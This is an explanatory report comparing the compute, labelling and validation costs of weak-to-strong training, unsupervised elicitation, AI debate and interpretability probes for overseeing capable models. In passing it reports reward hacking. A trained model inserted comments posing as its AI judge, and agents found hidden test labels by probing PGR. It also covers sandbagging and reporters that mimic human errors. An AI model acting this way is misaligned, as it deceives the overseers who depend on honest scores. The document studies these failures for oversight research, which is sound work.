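# The cost of elicitation, debate and interpretability as AI models grow

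## What elicitation, debate and interpretability are, and how their costs are counted

Elicitation, debate and interpretability are three families of methods for overseeing an AI model whose answers people can no longer check unaided. Ordinary training depends on checking. Reviewers rate a language model's outputs as good or bad, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more likely. When the reviewers are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Reviewers can't reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so they can't provide the ratings that training needs.

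Speed can make oversight hard, as well as difficulty. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own, can act faster than a person can review its work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says the overseer has to steer a more capable system with substantially fewer resources than that system uses, and without being able to reproduce its reasoning. A method that uses as many resources as the system it oversees therefore doesn't meet this requirement, even if its verdicts are perfect.

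Unreliable scores also do harm, because training leads models to exploit the errors in them. Earning a high score this way, instead of by doing the task well, is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the habits that scorers tend to reward by mistake. In the paper's experiments at Google DeepMind, a model that had only to convince a weaker AI judge of its solutions to mathematics problems began to insert comments written as if by the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, it did so about 90% of the time, and its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell.

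### Where the evidence comes from

Suppose a model has written a 50,000-line program, and its supervisor wants to know whether the program contains a hidden flaw, such as a way for an attacker to get in. It is too long for the supervisor to read in full, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

In elicitation, the supervisor tries to get the model that wrote the code to report what it already knows about the code's flaws. ("Know" here means only that the information plays a part in the model's computation.) Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor doesn't need to teach it about flaws. One way is to train the model on questions about short programs, where people can establish the right answer, and hope that it answers as truthfully about the long one. Another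 is weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supplies the labels, some of them wrong. Some methods use no outside labels. In the procedure of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of questions itself, and a loop then retrains it on most of those labels, relabels the rest and resolves contradictions. In all these methods, the supervisor relies on the model to generalize from the training cases to the case that nobody can check.

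That generalization can fail in a way that training does not reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in view of a camera, with a "reporter" attached that answers questions about what is happening. The reporter could be a direct translator, which puts into words what the model's computation represents, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. If asked about the 50,000 lines of code, the translator would mention a flaw that no reviewer could spot, but the simulator would call the code clean because a reviewer would. Both give the same answers on short, easy programs, so training on those gives the translator no advantage. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces them.

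Debate is a game, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), in which two AI agents receive the same question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. For example, one agent might maintain that a program is sound while the other points to a particular passage and explains how it fails. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, has to follow only the dispute. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as a question for experiment.

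Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory to explain how a short debate can settle a huge question. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but the opponent can ask for the count in each half of the range, say which half is wrong, and repeat this within that half until the disagreement concerns a single number, which the judge can test. The same halving would reduce a dispute over 50,000 lines to one line after 16 rounds, provided the flaw sat in one line. Flaws that arise from interactions between distant parts are harder to isolate this way. In the idealized version, with perfect play and a judge capable only of quick, polynomial-time checks, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, whereas an unopposed answer would let the same judge settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to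 verify. Irving and colleagues do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Interpretability examines a model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Google DeepMind (2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the internal workings and learned algorithms of AI models, and mentions among its uses the search for gaps between the reasoning a model communicates and the reasoning it carries out. To check the program, a supervisor could run the model over the code and look for activation patterns that accompany known flaws in other code. This does not depend on what the model or an opponent says, but someone has to establish what a given pattern represents.

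Some methods use interpretability for elicitation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, for finding what the model treats as true without using any labels. The method writes out each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and collects the activations for both. It then searches for a direction in those activations along which the two versions behave as a statement and its negation should: if one gets a probability of 0.9, the other should get about 0.1. A second term in the objective pushes the probe towards confident readings, since otherwise it could assign 0.5 to everything. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cautions that the direction may track some other prominent feature of the text instead of knowledge.

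For counting costs, it is useful to classify a method by what the supervisor relies on in the end. If the supervisor takes a probe's reading as the verdict, the method is interpretability, and the cost of reading activations recurs at every use. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe using such a probe to help decide how much weight each training label gets. The finished model then answers questions without the probe, so the method is elicitation and the probe is part of the training cost. The reporter of Christiano and colleagues is also elicitation because, although it draws on the model's internal computation, the supervisor trains it on questions and relies on its answers.

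### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

The alignment tax of a safety method is the money, time or performance lost by using it rather than leaving it out. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, published by the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes these. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more than they do to build or operate, and date-competitive if it can be ready at the same time or not much later. A system can be competitive in one way but not another, and which kind matters most depends on the circumstances. In a race where the first very capable system decides everything, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. The same delay hardly matters if AI systems take over the economy gradually, across decades,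 because cost and performance then decide the outcome.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, instead separates training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead, a test that combines money and time. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger insists on both because doing nothing is perfectly safe but useless, since it doesn't change what others build. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later used "implementation competitiveness" for the difficulty of carrying out a proposal.

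*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the researcher Jan Leike, divides the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax covers researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a freshly pretrained model to one that is aligned enough to release. Leike reports that this took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and later fell to about three, because the team could reuse code and data. A tax can also be negative if customers prefer the aligned model.

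Leike's most useful step is to express lost performance as extra compute. If the aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the baseline, it needs twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. Leike puts the tax at 40% in a second case, where the model needs four answers on 10% of tasks. That figure should be 30%, because one answer would have been needed anyway and only three are extra. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers.

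These vocabularies overlap but differ: Kokotajlo counts operating expenses as cost, while Leike converts extra compute at the time of use into performance terms. Particular methods are simpler to compare using four quantities: the fixed cost, incurred once per model; the per-use cost, incurred each time the model produces an output or someone inspects one; the hours of human work; and the delay.

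### Why heavy use makes the per-use cost decisive

The first two quantities combine into a single overhead:

overhead = (F + vN) / (C + cN)

Here F is the method's fixed cost, v is its cost per use, C is the cost of training the model, c is the cost of running the model once, and N is the number of uses. An overhead of 10% means the developer spends 10% more than it would without the method.

For example, a model might take 100 units of compute to train and 1 unit per use. One safety method might take more compute to build (F = 20) but less to run (v = 0.01) than a second method, with F = 1 and v = 0.5.

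| Uses (N) | Overhead with F = 20, v = 0.01 | Overhead with F = 1, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 49.5% |

The overhead is F/C if the model is never used, and it approaches v/c as use grows, regardless of what the method cost to build. The two methods cost the same at about 39 uses. The method that costs less to build is therefore cheaper overall for a research team that runs this model 20 times, while the one that costs less to run is cheaper for a company that runs it 10,000 times.

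Under this formula, a fixed cost that stays level while models get more expensive becomes a smaller share of the total. Leike's rough guess is that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost, and that most of this effort would have been about the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. For per-use costs, the overhead depends on v/c. If the overseer is a second model as large as the first, v rises in step with c and the ratio doesn't fall.

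Whether a method's cost falls mainly in F or in v depends partly on how people use it. Irving and colleagues point out that once debate has trained agents to answer under the threat of criticism, a user can take the opening answer and skip the argument. F is then large and v close to zero. A company that ran a full debate over every output would have a higher v. Because human judges' time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also propose having people judge some of the debates and training a model to predict their verdicts and judge the rest.

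Human hours can be included in F or v once someone assigns them a wage, but they should also be reported separately, because a total doesn't show whether the work needs a few specialists or many ordinary reviewers. The fraction cannot account for delay. A check that uses almost no compute may still delay every answer by a second, or a release by a month.

### Counting operations

Arithmetic operations are a convenient unit for compute. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A forward pass, one run of the model over one token, takes roughly two operations per parameter, because the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations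 as the forward pass, for a total of about six per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses these factors.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, specifies that the rule applies to the parameters that take part in processing a given token. Many large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so a forward pass takes about 74 billion operations per token rather than 1.3 trillion. The rule also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention usually made up less than 10% of the total operations for the models in the GPT-3 paper, but it grows with the length of the text.

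A concrete model makes later figures easier to judge. Gemma 3 27B, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is small beside the leading systems of late 2026, but its design is public, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained interpretability tools on every one of its layers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives it about 27 billion parameters, all of them active, and 14 trillion training tokens. The architecture that Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, prints has 62 layers and activations 5,376 numbers wide. From these figures:

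- one forward pass costs 2 × 27 billion, or about 54 billion operations per token, which is c if a "use" means one token;
- training cost 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is C.

The second figure is a slight underestimate because it leaves out Gemma 3's later fine-tuning and the computation done by the larger model whose outputs it was partly trained to imitate.

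Dividing C by c gives about 42 trillion tokens, the amount of use at which running the model has taken as much compute as training it. This is three times the amount of training text, because training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running takes two. The overhead depends mainly on F/C when use is well below that point, and on v/c when use is heavy, meaning well above it.

A second model of the same size that reads every token adds another 54 billion operations per token, an overhead of 100%. A simple probe has one weight for each activation number, so at a width of 5,376 it adds about 11,000 operations, or one part in five million. The gap widens as models grow. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the parameter count is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples the computation for a forward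 pass but only doubles the computation for the probe.

Operation counts do not measure memory use. Kenton and colleagues note that training would take twice as much memory if their two debaters had separate sets of parameters instead of sharing one.

### Performance gap recovered

Judging a method's overhead requires some measure of the method's benefit. For elicitation, and increasingly for debate, that measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. PGR requires three scores on the same test: the weak supervisor's score (the floor), the strong model's score after training on correct labels (the ceiling), and the strong model's score with the method under study.

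PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and a strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels and 72% after training on the supervisor's labels, then PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that the strong model did as well with the supervisor's labels as with correct ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor.

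Studies use different floors to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), which can change the result a great deal. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap. Their strong model reached 72.63% accuracy when trained against an AI judge alone, 74.74% when a critic was added, and 77.30% when trained with correct answers. They use the run without a critic as the floor, so debate recovered 2.11 of 4.67 percentage points. The judge model solves 66.70% of the problems by itself. With that as the floor, as in the original definition, the debate run scores 0.76 and the run without a critic scores 0.56. Using the run without a critic as the floor is the fairer test of debate because it isolates what the critic adds, but the resulting 0.45 shouldn't be compared with a PGR from a weak-to-strong experiment. A fraction also doesn't show the size of the gap, and here 45% amounts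 to about two percentage points of accuracy.

Computing PGR's ceiling requires correct labels, so researchers can measure PGR only on tasks where somebody can already check the answers. They have to infer whether the result carries over to tasks that nobody can check. Because the score is automatic, a machine can work to raise it without supervision, but this also leaves it open to reward hacking. Wen and colleagues set AI agents to raise PGR on a test with hidden answers, and some of the agents worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether PGR went up.

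## Elicitation with weak labels or none

Weak-to-strong training began in 2023 as an analogy for humans supervising superhuman models. Nobody had a superhuman model to supervise, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small language model supervise a large one. In 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, dropped the supervisor and had the model produce its own labels. Both methods need little compute, nearly all of it before anyone uses the finished model, but finding out whether they have worked is much harder than running them.

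### Weak-to-strong training in 2023

Burns and colleagues split each language dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (trained it further on a particular task) on the correct labels for the first half, then had it label the second half. They then fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those partly wrong labels. Another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on correct labels, set the ceiling for PGR. All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest.

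For the language tasks, the team turned 22 datasets into yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The other two tasks were chess puzzles, in which the model had to name the best move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human labeller preferred. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real use, because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

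Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the improvement varied widely. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, students sometimes recovered more than 40% when they were close in size to their supervisors, but close to none with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, they recovered roughly 10% and almost never more than 20%. Making the student larger while keeping the same supervisor raised the share recovered on the language tasks and lowered it on chess, so these results give no general rule for how recovery changes as models grow.

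Plain fine-tuning pushes the student to agree with its supervisor even where the supervisor is wrong. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which changes the target that the student trains towards:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3. If the student's own answer, rounded to 1, gets a weight α of 0.75, as it does for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, and the student still answers "yes". α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominate at the beginning. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

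This remedy doesn't carry over easily, and nothing the team tried worked in all three settings. The rounding threshold counts exactly half of each batch as "yes", which makes sense only when there are few possible answers and their proportions are known. On chess, the team got better results from bootstrapping, in which the small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a larger one still, and so on up to the student. On reward modelling, extra training on the conversation text, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR.

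### Searching for labels without a supervisor

The label-free method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* illustrates this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Logic requires only that each pair contain one true and one false statement, which leaves four possible labellings. But a pretrained model has learned a concept of harmlessness that groups honesty with correct code, so it predicts the label for either one more confidently after seeing the label for the other. The labelling that marks both as more harmless therefore scores highest.

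The score of a full set of labels is

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where this α is a different constant, usually 50 at the start. The second term is there because giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict. Trying every labelling is impossible (1,000 yes-or-no examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them), so the algorithm builds up a good one step by step:

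1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It draws another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to those already labelled. It may also redraw an old example, so early mistakes can be corrected.
3. The model reads the labelled examples in its prompt and predicts a label for the new one.
4. If two labels contradict each other, the algorithm tries the consistent alternatives for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
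5. If the total score has risen, the change stands. If it has fallen, the change stands only with some probability, which shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels. They tested the method with Llama 3 models on four tasks: judging solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote.

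| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Blog author's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The blog task stands in for tasks on which models outperform humans. Five hired annotators got about 60% of it right, so training on human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

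The largest experiment used Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. The researchers fine-tuned it on those labels to make a reward model, then trained an assistant against that reward model for 250,000 episodes. They trained a second assistant against a reward model built on production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants. They scored level on average, with the assistant trained without human labels ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code.

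The results are less favourable when the reward models are compared directly. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, the method beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Against 5,000 human labels, it won slightly on Haiku and lost on Sonnet. Anthropic reported that the label-free reward model also won in an earlier version of the experiment, which used only Haiku models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the advantage was smaller with the stronger model, the opposite of what a method meant for superhuman models needs. The researchers attribute the loss to abilities that Sonnet did not yet have and that good human labels could supply, and they expect the label-free method to win once models are broadly superhuman at the task.

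### Labels, training runs and search passes

Weak-to-strong training needs a supervisor with some knowledge of the task, and supplying that knowledge takes labelled data or paid human work. The chess experiments used 50,000 puzzles with correct answers to train the supervisor, which then labelled another 50,000 for the student. When people are the weak supervisors, their judgements are the labels, and the cost is their wages.

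Fine-tuning on weak labels takes little compute compared with the model's original training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Gemma 3 27B on 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through them twice, as Burns and colleagues did on the language tasks. That makes 50 million training tokens, against 14 trillion in the original training, or about one part in 280,000. Both kinds of training use the same compute per token, so the fraction of compute is the same. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to fine-tune, but the compute for its original training grows at least as fast. The confidence loss adds almost no compute because it reuses predictions the student has already computed. Bootstrapping adds a run for each intermediate model, and on chess each step also used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

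The label-free search needs more computation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that it takes 2.0 to 3.9 iterations per example, measured on sets of 128. These figures understate the work, because a single iteration can involve many runs of the model. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing the score takes one run over a prompt for every example labelled so far, so the number of runs grows with the square of the dataset's size. At 2.5 iterations per example, a set of 256 needs about 82,000 runs, and most of those prompts contain dozens or hundreds of other examples. Shrivastava and colleagues report that labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four H200 chips, which they found prohibitive.

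If each example has 100 tokens and nothing is stored between runs, labelling 256 examples with Gemma 3 27B means reading about 1.4 billion tokens, which takes only 0.003% of the operations used to train the model. The quadratic growth becomes a problem with tens of thousands of examples, and long examples don't fit into the prompt at all. The researchers therefore used the retraining loop for Claude 4 Sonnet. In each round, a separate copy of the model relabels each group of examples after being fine-tuned on all the other groups. With *k* groups and *r* rounds, this takes *r* × (*k* + 1) fine-tuning runs and about *r* × *k* times the compute of a single run over the whole dataset. Five groups and three rounds, for instance, would take as much compute as 15 runs over the whole dataset, though the copies in each round can train at the same time.

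| | Weak-to-strong training | Label search in the prompt | Label search by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed for training | Correct labels for the supervisor, or human judgements | None | None |
| Fine-tuning runs of the strong model | 1 | 1 | *r* × (*k* + 1) |
| Growth of compute with dataset size | Proportional | At least with the square | Proportional |
| Growth of compute with model size | Proportional | Proportional | Proportional |
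| Extra work per answer | None | None | None |

Elicitation looks attractive for a heavily used model because its per-use cost *v*, shown in the last row, is zero. Users run the same network they would have run anyway. *v* is no longer zero if a developer uses one of these methods to train a separate classifier and runs it on every output. Elicitation could also save a lot on labels. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements.

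The search may not even be necessary. Shrivastava and colleagues had models label examples by much simpler methods, such as taking their first guesses and removing the contradictions. On Alpaca and GSM8K, fine-tuning on these labels worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. One of the methods, which feeds a model's guesses back into its prompt, labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. With these methods, elicitation takes even less compute, but their success also makes the original results less impressive, because results on a benchmark where first guesses are nearly good enough are weak evidence about hard cases.

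### Imitated errors and coherent mistakes

The main objection to both methods is that the training signal may lead to something other than the truth. A weak-to-strong student may become the kind of simulator Christiano and colleagues describe and reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. A label-free search may settle on a coherent concept that isn't the one the developers intended. In either case the model's answers look orderly and confident, and developers can't detect the problem without correct labels.

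Burns and colleagues saw early signs of students imitating their weak supervisors. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then dropped during the first pass through the data. In principle, a student with unlimited data would fit the weak labels perfectly and end up with a PGR of zero, so more weak labels don't necessarily help. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have gained 15 percentage points of PGR over training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

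They reply that imitation turned out to be surprisingly hard. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although training rewarded copying, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. This fits their view that the labels only have to indicate which task is meant. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which the student inherits only the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest.

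This is less reassuring if human errors are easier to copy than those of small models, which Burns and colleagues accept may be the case. Language models have read vast amounts of human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say, whereas the students in 2023 had no special preparation for imitating small models. Burns and colleagues also raise a second problem, which is that the pretraining text probably contained answers to many of their test questions, or to similar ones. They respond to it with an experiment on image models that had never seen a classification label, in which students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

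*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test designed to make its label-free search fail. The researchers decided that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. The method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun isn't part of the model's concept of a good poem. This failure is fairly harmless, since no one would expect a model to have learned an arbitrary private taste. A more worrying case is a concept close to the truth but more prominent in the model, such as what most people believe.

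In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests of this kind. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution out of two to a mathematics problem, and most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another, the methods had to label public statements as factually correct or not. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness.

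Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The task resembles searching for a hidden flaw in 50,000 lines of mostly sound code. The score was the chance that a random safe sequence ranked above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. The only method to exceed 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, which scored 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers mixed mathematics with political value judgements, the methods were about as confident on the value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped only in part.

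These tests covered prompting and probes, but not weak-to-strong training or any method that fine-tunes the model. Canavan and colleagues also replaced the full label search with a related method that takes less compute. The tests therefore don't refute the 2025 results with Claude, but those results come from the easier conditions: balanced data, questions with definite answers, and no rival concept more prominent than the right one.

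*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines weak-to-strong training on data with misleading regularities, such as photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The theory predicts that the student will outperform the supervisor, given enough labels, if atypical pictures are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the two proportions differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish however many labels the supervisor provides. Experiments on image benchmarks agreed with these predictions. Liu and colleagues propose training the student again on the examples where it is most confident, which requires an extra training run but improved results across ten pairs of models.

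All of this assumes the model isn't trying to hide what it can do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports that weak supervision can restore the performance of models trained to underperform if it combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The MATS researchers who wrote it stress that this works only if the model can't tell training from deployment.

### Validation as the hidden cost

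These methods are meant to reduce the need for correct labels, but researchers still need them for testing. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, and kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside for a final test. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* needed no labels for the 7,168 training examples in its three main benchmarks, but the researchers needed labels for the 4,904 test examples.

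Shrivastava and colleagues tried to repeat the label search by running the published code on Alpaca. The share of correct labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the algorithm had finished with 256 examples. The original team confirmed that the settings were right. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search near the peak, but the procedure itself gave no reliable signal to stop, so anyone without them would have trained a model on the final set. Methods also need checking when they are transferred to a new model. Wen and colleagues took a weak-to-strong method that AI agents had found and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was within the noise.

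Measuring a model's accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,000 validation labels, whatever the size of the model or the training set. This is a trivial expense for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as long as people can produce the labels. Ruling out rare failures takes far more labels. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a developer needs about 3,000 checked cases without an error, and for less than once in 100,000, about 300,000. Each new kind of task needs its own sample. Correct labels also cost more as tasks get harder, and at some point nobody can supply them.

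Some recent work tries to get more out of a few good labels. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had models predict the values of different kinds of people. For groups with little presence in the pretraining data, they found that human answers to the questions where the model was least certain helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. They also found that, at equal accuracy, coherent labels generalize better than incoherent ones, though coherence presumably helps errors spread just as well when the concept is wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) aims to learn when a weak label can be trusted, because confidently wrong labels do the most damage once the data change.

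A theory that predicts when training without feedback should succeed could in principle replace some of the testing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes one, supported so far by preliminary experiments. Developers could also validate on easier problems and assume the result holds for harder ones, but the evidence for that is mixed. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on somewhat harder puzzles but did no better on the hardest ones than models without the training.

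Validation therefore adds to the cost of elicitation, though only modestly for most tasks today. Ordinary training on human labels needs testing too, but developers can set aside some of the labels they already have, whereas with a label-free method they have to collect test labels separately. The added cost becomes serious on tasks that people can't check, which are the tasks these methods were invented for. For such tasks, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* says that people must still confirm that the model has understood their instructions as intended, and suggests using other oversight techniques, such as having models criticize each other's answers. The cost of elicitation then includes the cost of those techniques.

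## Debate training at Google DeepMind

The most detailed evidence on the added cost of having models criticize each other's answers comes from the debate experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained a model on mathematics with a weaker model as its only grader, then repeated the training with a critic that attacked each solution before the grader saw it. Without the critic, accuracy rose and then fell as the model learned to fool the grader, but with the critic it rose further and did not fall. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from training, so people who use the finished model don't pay for the debate or wait for it.

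### How the training game works

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model scores answers in place of human reviewers. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next, so they chose a judge weaker than the model being trained. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, keeping the judge's parameters fixed. The two models initially solved about the same share of the problems, but the Flash model had more potential to improve with training and soon solved more.

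The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. Every problem had a known answer, but in the main runs the team used these answers only to measure progress. One round of debate goes as follows:

1. The generator reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, then writes a critique. Its limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
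3. The judge reads the visible text and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, independently.
4. The generator's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The generator and the critic are the same network with different prompts, so every update affects both. For each problem, the procedure picks one turn at random to train. If it picks the solution, the network writes several solutions, each followed by a single critique and the votes. If it picks the critique, the network writes one solution and several critiques of it. About half of each batch therefore trains the generator and half trains the critic.

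The team compared four debate runs with three runs that had no critic. In one more run, they replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer, to give an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

### Accuracy that stays at its peak

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, the gain behind debate's PGR of 45%.

The two-point gain is small, and the statistics overstate its certainty. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this figure is overconfident. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, but they tend to succeed or fail together because problems vary in difficulty. The upper limit also comes from a single run.

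The difference between the two runs after the peak matters more than the difference between their peaks. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and held. As with weak-to-strong training, developers need correct answers to find the peak, and they use an AI judge when they have none. The PGR of 45% compares the two peaks, but the developer of the run without a critic could only have stopped at its peak by luck. If a developer trains too long, the critic improves accuracy by more than two points.

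To track the hacking itself, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgement, and 0 means the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.52. If the generator then learns to write more persuasively, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the MCC drops to 0.34, although the generator solves no more problems than before. The MCC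 fell steadily in the runs without a critic and held up for much longer in those with one.

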